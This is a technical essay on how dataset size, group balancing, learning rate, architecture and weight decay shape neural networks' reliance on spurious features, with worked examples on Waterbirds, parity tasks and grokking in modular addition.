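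Reweighting to equal groups also makes the two sets of pushes cancel, so a reweighted network should learn to use the bird first, whatever its size. Reweighting loses its effect only later, as the network fits every example. This may be why early stopping works well with objectives that favour small groups. After a single pass through the data, group DRO reached 86.0% accuracy on the worst group.

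### What more images do change

A network may not end up using the feature it learns first. The outcome depends on the number of exceptions, (1 − a)N, which grows with the training set. At a = 0.95, there are 240 exceptions among 4,800 images and 2,400 among 48,000. Memorising each exception requires extra weight.

Suppose that memorising an image costs one unit, that the bird rule costs 100 units more than the background rule, and that the bird rule misreads a share e of the training images. The bird rule is then cheaper overall when

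N > 100 / (1 − a − e)

With a = 0.95 and e = 0.01, this happens at 2,500 images, which include 125 exceptions. With e = 0.06 it never happens, because in a set of any size the bird rule leaves more images to memorise than the background rule does. The 2020 theorem describes a case of the second kind. The formula has the same form as the one for the crossover between description lengths, with weight in place of bits.

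More data can also reduce reliance on a shortcut when no memorising is involved. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse linear regression on inputs with a core part, which determines the label up to noise, and a spurious part, which does not affect it. To measure spurious reliance, they replace the core part of an input with one from an unrelated example and calculate how strongly the model's output still varies with the original label. This reliance is zero on average when there are more examples than input coordinates and no penalty on the weights, even though the two parts are correlated. Adding a penalty on the weights makes the reliance positive.

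An example with two coordinates shows why. Let the core and spurious coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and let the label equal the core coordinate. With unlimited data and no penalty, the best weights are (1, 0). With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squared weights, they are about (0.73, 0.23), because splitting the weight between two correlated coordinates reduces the sum of squares and loses only a little accuracy. With a penalty of 0.01 times the sum, they are about (0.95, 0.04).

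Bombari and Mondelli prove that, when examples greatly outnumber coordinates and the data meet some further conditions, the penalty that gives the lowest in-distribution loss lies in a range where reliance on the background is positive and increases with the penalty. A designer who tunes the penalty on ordinary test data will therefore choose a model that relies on the background to some extent. This reliance lowers the test loss because the background helps make up for errors in estimating the core weights from limited data.

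They also show that a very wide model with one layer of random features behaves like linear regression with a penalty, even if nobody adds one. For inputs with 2d coordinates and n examples, this built-in penalty is

2dκ / n

where κ depends on the activation function and is about 0.1 for tanh. With d = 400 and n = 2,000 the penalty is about 0.04, and in their simulations such a model did rely on the spurious part. With ten times as many examples it would be 0.004, provided that the model was still much wider than the training set was large. A different activation function brought the penalty down to about 0.005 at the original size, and the reliance almost disappeared.

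The regression and the 2020 theorem, in which large training sets did not help, differ because they make different assumptions about the core feature. In the regression, the background adds no information once the core part is known exactly, and more data let the model learn this. In the theorem, the core feature is too noisy to determine the label, so the background remains useful in distribution however large the training set is. For photographs, whether more data helps depends on how well the network can recognise the birds.

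### Larger steps

The step size of gradient descent also affects how much a network relies on shortcuts, even when the training data stay the same. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks with a range of step sizes on several datasets, including Waterbirds, the celebrity portraits and a ten-class version of the paired images with some exceptions added. Larger steps made the networks more robust to the spurious correlations. The researchers attribute much of the effect to exceptions that the network gets wrong with high confidence.

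The cross-entropy gradient could explain how a few counterexamples outweigh many images that fit the shortcut. Each image contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Suppose a network classifies 100 birds by background, which matches the bird in all but five images, and gives its answer a probability of 0.9. The 95 matching images then contribute a total of 9.5 and the five exceptions 4.5. If the network's confidence rises to 0.99, the totals become 0.95 and 4.95, so the exceptions dominate the update.

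Large step sizes do not fully solve the problem. The ResNet50 that scored 60.0% on its worst group in 2019 already used the largest step size at which training was stable.

### When to add images and when to balance them

Fazla and Hashemi trained networks on four datasets, using a random tenth of each, a tenth with the groups balanced, all of the data, and all of the data with the groups balanced. In this version of the coloured digits, colour matches the label 99.5% of the time. The other two datasets are also image collections with misleading contexts. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

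| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| All | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Balanced tenth | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| All, groups balanced | 90.0% | 81.5% | 75.7% | 74.5% |

The first two rows show the effect of more data at a fixed correlation. Ten times as many images helped on every dataset, most of all on the coloured digits, where exceptions are rarest. A random tenth of Waterbirds contains only about 24 exceptions, of which five or six are waterbirds on land. A network can easily memorise so few examples, and it learns little from them about how such birds vary.

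On three of the four datasets, however, a balanced subset a tenth the size gave better results than the full unbalanced dataset. The Waterbirds subset contains at most the same 56 waterbirds on land, yet training on it raised worst-group accuracy by more than 11 points. The number of counterexamples a network needs therefore depends on how many matching images are in the training set. For networks like these, a few dozen in the smallest group can be enough if matching images do not heavily outnumber them, but 240 in total can be too few if they do.

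Whether to discard the surplus images or keep them is less clear. The balanced tenth did better than balanced training on all the images on Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, and worse on the other two datasets. Discarding images makes the network less likely to memorise a small minority, but it also removes examples of the core feature. That loss should matter most when the core feature is hard to learn or the smallest group is tiny. On the coloured digits, results from the balanced tenth also had a spread of about 14 points between runs. The natural alternative is to keep all the images and reweight them, as long as a penalty or early stopping keeps the network from fitting every example.

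Balancing the training set lowers accuracy on new photographs that follow the original distribution. On Waterbirds, average accuracy was 98.0% after training on all the images and 93.7% after training on a balanced subset a tenth the size. A designer who expects new photographs to have the same backgrounds as the old ones would do better to leave the data unbalanced and collect more.

Balancing also requires knowing which images are exceptions. Fazla and Hashemi avoid this by training a first network to exaggerate whatever it learns earliest, then preferentially selecting images on which that network's loss stays high. Training on a tenth of Waterbirds chosen this way gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, close to the result with known groups. Like Yunis's blocking method, this helps only if the network learns the shortcut before the intended rule.

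## Parity tasks: when the reliable rule is hard to learn

Some reliable rules are much harder to learn than the difference between waterbirds and landbirds. Parity is the standard test case because experimenters can make it harder to learn by adding bits, and it still gives the right label for every example.

### A rule that gives no partial credit

Suppose each string of four bits is labelled 1 if exactly one of its first and third bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. The string 1001 is labelled 1, and 1011 is labelled 0. This rule is the parity of the first and third bits, since the label shows whether they contain an odd or an even number of ones. The other two bits are irrelevant.

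The first bit alone doesn't help a learner predict the label, because four of the eight strings that start with 1 have the label 1 and four have the label 0. The four positions have 16 possible subsets, counting the empty set, and each subset defines a parity rule. The correct rule matches all 16 labels, and each of the others matches exactly eight. A guess that contains one of the two relevant bits therefore scores no better than a guess that contains neither. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares the task to finding which of many switches control a light bulb, when each controlling switch always reverses the bulb's state. The data look like random noise until the learner has found the whole set.

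A few examples contain enough information to identify the rule, but finding it is hard. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, explain that about k log n examples are enough to identify k relevant bits out of n, but that a learner that uses only noisy averages over examples needs about nᵏ of those averages. If eight of 16 bits are relevant, there are 12,870 possible rules. Each random example contradicts about half of the wrong ones, so after 20 examples there is only about a 1% chance that any wrong rule still fits.

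Gradient descent works with averages, and they reveal very little about a parity. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, consider M possible rules that are uncorrelated with one another, as parities are. They prove that, for any network and any setting of its weights, the average gradient varies between one possible rule and another with a variance of at most

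G² / M

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. If half the bits are relevant, M is 252 for 10 bits and 705,432 for 22, so the bound is 2,800 times smaller for the longer strings. In their experiments, which used random sets of relevant bits, a network made no progress beyond guessing at around 30 bits.

Networks can still learn shorter parities. Barak and colleagues found that accuracy typically stays near 50% for a long time and then rises abruptly to 100%. During the plateau, the gradient differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits, and this difference builds up over many steps before it affects accuracy. The network is not searching at random, because some random searches would succeed early and none of a million runs did.

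Edelman and colleagues show that the number of examples needed to learn a parity also depends on the network's width, the length of training and the random initial weights. A wider network can learn the same parity from fewer examples, because it has more units that might start with useful weights.

### Setting availability and predictivity separately

Paren uses parities to build datasets in which each feature has a chosen availability and predictivity. A feature is a block of bits, half of them relevant. A longer block makes the feature less available. To give a feature a predictivity of 80%, Paren flips one relevant bit in 20% of the examples, which reverses the parity so that it disagrees with the label. Placing several blocks side by side gives a dataset with several features. One of them can be both perfectly reliable and very hard to learn, which is difficult to arrange in photographs.

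The experiments compare a plain three-layer network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), which receives the whole string at once, with a small Transformer, the kind of network used in language models. The Transformer reads the bits as a sequence and uses a mechanism called attention to control how much information each position takes from earlier ones.

### Too little data or too little training

In the simplest experiment, the data contained one parity without noise, and each network trained for at most 10,000 steps on batches of 256 examples. The MLP reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The Transformer also learned 16 bits from 8,000 examples, but larger training sets made it worse. When every batch was a new random sample, it could not learn even 12 bits.

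The next table gives the Transformer's accuracy on an 18-bit parity. The "fixed" columns show accuracy after 10,000 training steps. In the "scaled" columns, the number of steps is 1.25 times the number of training examples, so training uses each example about 320 times.

| Training examples | Uses of each example, fixed | Fixed: training | Fixed: test | Scaled: training | Scaled: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
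| 2,400 | 1,067 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 320 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 107 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 32 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 240,000 | Not run | Not run | Not run | 100% | 100% |

After 10,000 steps, the Transformer did little better than guessing on new strings, whether it was trained on 2,400 or 80,000 examples. Test accuracy alone does not show that the two networks failed for different reasons. The one trained on 2,400 examples had too little data, and memorised almost all of the training labels without learning the parity. With 80,000 examples, the network could not even label the training set correctly because it needed more steps, and it learned the parity perfectly when trained for 100,000.

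When the number of training steps grew with the data, larger training sets helped the Transformer too. The longest parity it learned reliably rose from 14 bits with 2,400 examples to 20 bits with 240,000. Small differences in the table mean little, however. At 8,000 examples, both sets of columns describe the same experiment, with 10,000 steps, but their test accuracies differ by five points.

Paren argues that larger training sets slow the Transformer even when the number of steps grows in proportion, but the results don't show that the larger set slowed the learning of the parity itself. On 22 bits, training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples and 77.1% with 240,000 examples and ten times as many steps, while test accuracy was 59.7% and 70.2% respectively. Much of the smaller set's higher training accuracy must therefore have come from memorisation, which is easier with 24,000 labels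 than with 240,000.

The results for small training sets also depend on when training stops. Paren ended a run once training accuracy reached 99.99%, whereas Barak and colleagues found that networks trained on small samples sometimes learned the parity well after fitting every example. (The modular addition experiments examine this delay.)

### Why a smaller training set can be faster

Other researchers have found the same effect of a fixed training budget on larger tasks. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained Transformers to multiply two integers of up to a million and give the remainder after division by 67. Every network processed 600 million examples in total, but the number of distinct examples varied:

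| Distinct examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.4% |
| 25 million | 40.4% |
| 50 million | 59.5% |
| 100 million | 5.4% |
| New examples throughout | 3.0% |

With 10 million distinct examples or fewer, the networks overfitted, and with 100 million they had not trained for long enough. When Charton and Kempe extended training to two billion examples, counting repeats, five of the 19 networks with 100 million distinct examples learned the task, but none of the networks given only new examples did. Mixing repeated and new examples worked better still. Networks that saw 25 million examples 18 times each and another 150 million once reached 92% accuracy without the longer training.

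Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, found that a network can learn faster from a smaller training set even when its examples are not repeated more often, which would be an obvious explanation for the speedup. They trained an MLP on a parity of six bits out of 20 and used the entire training set at every step, so each example was used once per step regardless of the set's size. With 16,384 examples, the network learned the parity in 1,500 steps. With all 1,048,576 possible strings, it needed more than 2,000 steps, and each step took 64 times as much computation.

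The proposed explanation is that small samples contain accidental correlations between bits and labels. In a random sample of N strings, these correlations are about 1/√N, or 0.8% for 16,384 strings, and they disappear in the full set. They don't indicate which bits are relevant, but they make the weights of the output layer grow early in training. The gradient for the first layer is multiplied by those weights, so the first layer, which has to find the relevant bits, then learns faster.

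Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified network and a parity of two bits out of d. The network trains first on N examples, with N between d and d², and then on the full distribution. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of steps it needs is at most proportional to

(Nd)^(1/4)

so using 16 times as many examples in the first phase doubles this bound. Their experiments support the proposed cause. Starting with a small set of randomly labelled examples sped up learning about as much as starting with correctly labelled ones. Adjusting the initial weights or the step size of each layer could close the gap between small and large training sets in MLPs, and similar adjustments to the attention weights narrowed it in Transformers.

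This account fits a detail of Paren's results that repetition cannot explain. There are 4,096 strings of 12 bits, so a Transformer trained on new random samples for 10,000 steps sees each string about 625 times. That Transformer scored 49.9%, while one trained on a fixed set of 80,000 examples, which almost certainly includes every string, scored 97.5%. The main difference is that the same strings remain more frequent throughout training on the fixed set, whereas the unevenness of new samples averages out.

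Liu and colleagues' MLPs learned faster from smaller training sets, whereas Paren's did better with larger ones. The optimiser may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues used SGD, but Paren used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight according to its recent gradients. This might keep small output weights from slowing learning in the first layer.

A similar effect occurs in large language models, though perhaps for another reason. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B on worked solutions to problems. Training on 400 examples 128 times each gave scores 12 to 26 percentage points higher than training on 51,200 examples once. They do not establish the cause, but models trained once on each example finished only 24% of their answers, compared with about 89% after 32 repetitions. Part of the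 gain may therefore come from learning to finish an answer. Liu and colleagues do not expect the effect they found to be visible in most ordinary text, and it does not occur in linear regression.

### A reliable rule among easier ones

The single-parity experiments contain no shortcut. Paren also trained networks on pairs of parities. One parity always had eight bits and was right 85% of the time, while the other had between six and 12 bits and was right between 50% and 100% of the time. The less reliable feature was wrong whenever the more reliable one was, so combining them gave no advantage. With 80,000 or more examples, both architectures used the more reliable feature in every case, provided that the Transformer was trained for more steps as the dataset grew.

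The two features disagree on few examples when they are almost equally predictive. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 85%, they disagree on 5% of examples, which is 400 out of 8,000 or 4,000 out of 80,000. The larger set therefore gave the networks enough evidence to choose the better feature, and both networks could learn a parity of 12 bits.

A harder dataset had five weak features, each right 60% of the time, and one perfect feature of up to 14 bits. Both architectures trained on 8,000 examples for 100,000 steps. They failed to use the perfect feature when it had 10 or more bits, unless the weak features had only two bits each, in which case they failed only at 14 bits.

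A majority vote of the five weak features is right about 68% of the time, so roughly 2,500 of the 8,000 training examples are counterexamples to it. Both architectures still reached about 99.9% training accuracy without using the longer perfect features, so they memorised at least about a third of the labels.

Paren concludes that the networks had too little data to learn the perfect feature. Yet 8,000 examples had been enough to learn a 16-bit parity on its own. The weak features offer a shortcut, but they also add bits that the network has to search through to find the relevant ones. The table gives the number of possible sets of relevant bits on either side of each failure point.

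| Length of each weak feature | Longest perfect feature used | Possible sets | Shortest perfect feature not used | Possible sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 12 bits | 74,613 | 14 bits | 346,104 |
| 4 bits | 8 bits | 20,475 | 10 bits | 142,506 |
| 6 bits | 8 bits | 73,815 | 10 bits | 658,008 |

The networks succeeded whenever there were fewer than 75,000 possible sets and failed whenever there were more than 140,000. The number of sets to search could therefore explain the whole pattern without any effect from the shortcut. Replacing the weak features with random bits of the same length would distinguish between the two explanations.

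Training on entirely new examples in every batch, which made memorisation impossible, improved the MLP's accuracy in all the settings but often lowered the Transformer's. Paren attributes the drop to the Transformer's strong simplicity bias, which leaves it with little to learn when no simple function predicts the label well. Liu and colleagues describe slow training on evenly sampled data, which could also contribute.

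### Noise and the choice of architecture

When Paren made a single parity less predictive, the Transformer performed better than the MLP, which tended to memorise the exceptions. This agrees with earlier work comparing Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) found that Transformers learned simple functions of a few bits almost perfectly even when some of the training labels were wrong, while LSTMs overfitted. They measured simplicity by sensitivity, the average number of single-bit changes to an input that would change the answer.

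Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, put the noise in the inputs instead, flipping each bit with probability p after computing the label. Transformers learned a parity of four bits out of 20 from such data more often than LSTMs did. This may seem surprising, since a parity is as sensitive as a function of its relevant bits can be. But an odd number of flips reverses the parity and an even number leaves it unchanged, so the parity of k noisy bits still matches the label with probability

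½ + ½(1 − 2p)ᵏ

For k = 4 and p = 0.1 this is about 70%, and no simpler function does better than guessing.

Most functions behave differently from parity. Suppose the label is 1 only when three particular bits are all 1, and p is 0.3. When the noisy bits are 111, the probability that the original bits were also 111 is only 0.7³, or 34%, so the best prediction is 0 for every input. A network that predicts the noisy data as well as possible will therefore always predict 0 instead of learning the intended rule, and more data of the same kind won't change that.

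Peters and colleagues tested Transformers on 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits. The Transformers predicted almost as well as possible on noisy inputs but usually failed to learn the original function. In a further test, a much less sensitive function was slightly more accurate on noisy inputs than the original. Transformers learned the less sensitive function, while LSTMs memorised the training data. When the training objective also rewarded sensitivity, Transformers could learn the original function, but only within a narrow range of reward strengths.

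Paren's comparison of architectures is less controlled than the tests by Peters and colleagues, who searched for good training settings for both kinds of network. Paren's Transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the MLP and a lower learning rate. It also used weight decay and dropout, which discourage memorisation, while the MLP used neither, so the Transformer's resistance to noise may come partly from those settings. A shortage of weights does not explain the Transformer's trouble with long parities, since an MLP with about 2,000 weights learned 18 bits from new samples while a Transformer with about 40,000 struggled with eight. All of these networks used Adam or its variant AdamW. Every string in the artificial data was equally likely, whereas natural data contain many rare cases.

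The ranking of the architectures can also reverse on another task. *Pointer Value Retrieval* (Zhang, Raghu and colleagues, 2021) used strings of 11 digits in which the first digit points to a group of the others, and the label is the last digit of that group's sum. MLPs fitted small training sets perfectly but did no better than guessing on new strings. Their test accuracy rose sharply once the training set was large enough. Transformers needed fewer examples than MLPs to learn the harder versions of the task. With more than about ten million examples, the MLPs had difficulty fitting even the training data.

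## Modular addition: the training-set size at which memorising loses

Some of Barak and colleagues' parity networks learned the rule long after they had fitted every training example. Researchers call this delay grokking, and much of the work on it uses modular addition, which works like the hours on a clock. In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and a sum that reaches 113 starts again from 0, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. A network trains on some of them and is tested on the rest.

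In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer Transformers on this task. In one run, the network answered every training pair correctly by step 200. Its loss on the other pairs began to fall only around step 3,500, and it added them well by step 6,000. Anyone who stopped the run at step 1,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

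The inputs contain no spurious feature, so the choice is between memorising the answers and adding.

### Addition as rotation

Earlier work by Nanda and colleagues identified the method that these networks end up using. It treats each number as an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, and the network represents that angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the two numbers with the identity

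cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching identity for the sine. This gives the angle for a + b, and the sum wraps around at 113 because a full turn leads back to the start. The network's score for each candidate answer c is

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over a few frequencies. For the right answer, every term equals 1.

One frequency is not enough in practice. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so the network could barely distinguish them. Adding k = 40 lowers each neighbour's total to 0.39, against 2 for the right answer, but the answers three places away still score 1.91. A few more frequencies remove such near-ties. A network typically uses the frequencies that were strongest in its random initial weights, so two networks can use the same method with different frequencies.

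### Why memorising gets more expensive

A network that answers every training pair correctly can still lower its cross-entropy by raising the scores of the right answers, which makes it more confident. Higher scores usually need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a mechanism inside the network efficient if it produces high scores for the right answers from small weights. If the trigonometric method is more efficient than memorising, gradient descent can reduce the total loss by strengthening the trigonometric method and weakening memorisation, even at perfect training accuracy.

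The size of the training set affects only one of the two mechanisms. A memorising network has to store something for almost every new pair, whereas the trigonometric method already gives the right answer for it. Suppose that, at a given level of confidence, memorising needs squared weights of 0.5 per training pair and the trigonometric method needs 700 in total. For N pairs and a weight-decay strength of λ, the penalties are

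(λ/2) × 0.5N for memorising and (λ/2) × 700 for the trigonometric method.

They are equal at N = 1,400. Below this critical dataset size, memorising needs a smaller sum of squared weights, and above it the trigonometric method does. The calculation resembles the one for coloured digits, with squared weights in place of bits. The weight-decay strength λ cancels out, so increasing it should change how fast the network switches but not the critical size.

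The delay requires the trigonometric method to be both more efficient than memorising and slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers, a general one that was right everywhere and a memorising one that was right only on the training pairs. Gradient descent adjusted the strength of each table. When the general table needed half the weight norm of the memorising one but grew more slowly at first, test loss fell late, as in grokking. When it needed twice the norm, test loss never fell. When both tables started equally strong, test loss fell at once.

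### Testing the theory

The first of the theory's four predictions concerns the size of the weights. Varma and colleagues measured memorising on its own by giving the training pairs random labels, which no rule can predict. They measured the trigonometric method on its own by training on large sets and keeping networks whose scores followed the cosine formula almost entirely. For a given score, memorising networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, and trigonometric networks did not. However, efficiency varied a good deal between random seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than trigonometric ones, so the critical size also varies between seeds.

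Two more predictions concern ungrokking, the researchers' term for a return to memorising. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until accuracy was perfect, then continued training on a small subset. If the subset is below the critical size, memorising is more efficient than the general method, so the network should lose the general method. Test accuracy did fall to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. As predicted, final test accuracy dropped sharply below a certain subset size, which was almost the same whatever the strength of weight decay. Nine other tasks gave broadly similar results.

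I find this the most persuasive of the tests. The network already had the right rule, every remaining example agreed with it, and no new examples were added that could overwrite it. Yet the rule was unstable under further training, which is hard to explain if grokking only means eventually finding the rule.

The last prediction is less definite. Near the critical size, a network might end up using one mechanism or a mixture, and a mixture would give middling accuracy on new pairs. Varma and colleagues trained networks with ten random seeds at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least 6 of the 200 runs ended in clear partial generalisation, one of them at 83% accuracy.

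Even those six may not have finished learning. In another run, with 1,532 pairs, accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, or passes over the training set, and stayed there for 10 million more. Then the weights suddenly shrank and accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network had found a more efficient version of the trigonometric method, and they expect that many of the networks that generalised partially would have generalised fully with more training. The runs in which networks returned to memorising are better evidence for stable mixtures, because intermediate-sized subsets also led to middling accuracy there.

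### One threshold or several?

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that a single critical size is too simple. A network that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, while networks that started from the trigonometric method kept about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. With those smaller training sets, the networks that started from the trigonometric method also ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. Gradient descent can therefore keep a network memorising even when another solution has a lower training loss. The efficiency theory describes which solution is more efficient, but a network may need considerably more data, or time, to find it.

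Training time matters because grokking slows drastically near the threshold. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, put the threshold at about 25% of the pairs. Their networks failed to generalise on addition modulo 107 with 20% of the pairs (about 2,290), even after 30,000 steps. Varma and colleagues' networks generalised from 12% of the pairs modulo 113, but took millions of epochs. The 25% figure is better read as the data needed to generalise within a particular training budget.

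Singh and colleagues also got a network to generalise below their threshold. They trained a teacher network on 35% of the pairs modulo 113 until it grokked. They then trained a student on addition modulo 107 to match both the correct answers and the teacher's probabilities, a technique known as distillation. They matched the probabilities at the plus sign, before the modulus appeared in the input, so that the student would learn what the two tasks have in common. The student generalised from both 25% and 20% of its pairs. It needed less data on its own task only because the teacher had already learned a similar one from about 4,470 pairs.

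The threshold also varies with the task. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a small Transformer (11,856 weights) on sums such as ab + cd modulo M, with 10,000 possible inputs. Ootani counted a run as successful if it reached 70% accuracy on new inputs. With 2,000 training examples, all ten runs succeeded for M = 8 but only four for M = 10. With 3,000 examples, all ten runs succeeded for each value of M.

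Close to the threshold, rounding errors can decide the outcome. Ootani repeated 300 runs with the same seeds but a different number of processor threads, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers. The outcome flipped in 49 of them, though the overall success rate did not detectably change. A single run near the threshold is therefore poor evidence of whether a training set is large enough.

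### Grokking without weight decay

The efficiency theory depends on weight decay, yet networks can grok without it. In Ootani's weight-decay experiment, a fifth of the runs without weight decay succeeded. The success rate rose to 90% as weight decay increased, then fell to zero when weight decay became too strong.

Singh and colleagues argue that neither weight decay nor shrinking weights can be the main explanation, because their student networks generalised without weight decay while the total size of their weights kept growing. But these students learned from a teacher's probabilities, which also favoured the general method. Without a teacher, a network trained on 30% of the pairs generalised within 15,000 steps with weight decay but not without it. The experiment therefore shows only that weights need not shrink when a network learns from a teacher's probabilities.

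*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports a cleaner counterexample, in which multilayer perceptrons grokked modular addition without a teacher or weight decay and relied on a similarly small set of frequencies. In its account, weight decay instead helps by keeping the network's scores small enough to avoid a rounding problem. As the scores grow, rounding can turn the probability of the right answer into exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic with two candidate answers, this happens once their scores differ by about 17. The example's loss and gradient are then zero, so the network learns nothing more from it.

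Varma and colleagues had anticipated the objection, since earlier experiments had already produced grokking without weight decay. They accept that their explanation is incomplete, but not that it is wrong. They suggest that some other effect, such as gradient descent's tendency towards large margins, also favours efficient mechanisms, and that the speed of the switch depends on the sum of this effect and that of weight decay. This would explain why grokking slows down as weight decay gets weaker but doesn't disappear when it reaches zero. The reply is reasonable, but nobody in this exchange has measured the second effect separately, so for now it shows how the theory could survive the objection but adds little evidence for it.

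Long training without weight decay also produces behaviour that the theory does not predict. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that learned to generalise and then lost the ability after about ten million steps, although their training set had not changed.

### Which learning rules lead to grokking

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) compared learning rules on addition modulo 31 in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. Their term "learning rule" includes how training computes a signal for each weight and the optimiser that turns those signals into updates. All the rules fitted the training set. Ordinary gradients led to grokking with Adam and eight other optimisers, including Muon.

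Four of the training rules produced networks that only memorised the training data, with test accuracy near zero after 15,000 epochs. Two of these rules replace part of the gradient calculation with fixed random matrices. The third keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient, and the fourth adds a fixed term at right angles to the gradient.

Weight decay may explain the split. Once a network has fitted its training set, its weights can change in many directions without affecting any training answer. An ordinary gradient doesn't push the weights in those directions, so weight decay gradually shrinks the weights along them. A signal that isn't a true gradient can keep them large. At the end of training, the average size of the weights in these directions was between 5.3 and 8.5 for rules that led to grokking, and between 26 and 135 for rules that led to memorising. Among runs with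 the same rule, however, this measure did not predict the outcome.

The learning rule also affected how many neurons carried out the trigonometric method. With ordinary gradients and Adam, the first hidden layer behaved as if it were using about 154 of its 256 neurons. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received an equally strong signal, the number rose to 254. The two networks differed by only a few percent in the total size of their weights and in how far the right answer's score led the others, so they were about equally efficient as Varma and colleagues define it. Although efficiency can help explain why a network stops memorising, it can't explain which of these versions of the method the network learns.

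The difference affects how quickly the network can then learn something else. The network that used fewer neurons learned subtraction in 640 epochs, largely by using neurons that had been idle. The other took 1,540 epochs, about as long as a network trained from scratch.

### How long the switch takes

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured the time to generalise for multilayer perceptrons on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The sweep had 384 combinations of settings, and 297 runs generalised within 150,000 steps. For those runs, the onset time followed roughly

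T ∝ H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64)

where H is the width of the network, D the fraction of pairs in the training set, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. The formula explains 73% of the variation in log T.

| Setting doubled | Onset time divided by |
|---|---|
| Fraction of pairs used for training | 4.1 |
| Weight decay | 1.6 |
| Learning rate | 1.4 |
| Width | 1.2 |

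Halving the onset time takes about 40% more data or, if the formula holds that far, a network 13 times as wide. The strength of weight decay also mattered less with more data, as expected if more data and stronger weight decay both work against memorising.

The formula does not cover the threshold, because the smallest training sets contained 30% of the pairs. If it held at 12%, grokking would be only about 6.5 times slower, but Varma and colleagues saw runs with training sets of that size take millions of epochs. They note that the time rises faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks.

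Kataria also proposes a boundary at a weight decay of about 1.0, below which memorising is stable. Nearly all runs at or above this value generalised, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. But at most 192 of the 297 runs that generalised could have had a weight decay of 1.0 or more, so at least 105 generalised below the proposed boundary. Some of the runs that failed might have generalised if trained for more steps. The measurements are consistent with weight decay mainly affecting how quickly a network generalises.

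Kataria tracked the weights in 14 runs with a substantial delay between memorising and generalising. In every one, the total size of the weights decreased during the delay, typically to 42% of its earlier value. The efficiency theory predicts this decrease, but all these runs used weight decay, which shrinks weights anyway.

Too much weight decay prevents the network from fitting even the training set. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23, each trained on 368 of the 529 pairs. One example run grokked with a weight decay of 0.00012. Another, with about ten times as much weight decay and a somewhat lower learning rate, fitted the training pairs and then lost that fit. The claim that the critical size does not depend on weight decay can therefore hold only where weight decay is low enough for the network to keep fitting the training pairs.

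### More data beyond the threshold

In modular addition, the delay between fitting the training pairs and generalising shrinks as the training set grows, and eventually disappears. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, found that with about 2,000 training pairs, near the threshold, a network took about 3,500 steps to generalise. With much larger sets it took about 500, roughly as long as it needed to fit the training pairs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 20% of the pairs modulo 97 because larger fractions would remove the delay it studies.

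On other tasks, learning can slow down again as the training set grows. Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, therefore distinguish the smallest training set that permits generalisation from the one that reaches it in the fewest training steps. When small Transformers multiplied three-digit numbers, more data sped up learning at first and then made little difference. When they filled in a 6 × 6 table that scores how well two short DNA strings match, learning was fastest at an intermediate training-set size. The proposed reason, as in the parity experiments of Liu and colleagues, is that accidental patterns in small samples help the network start learning.

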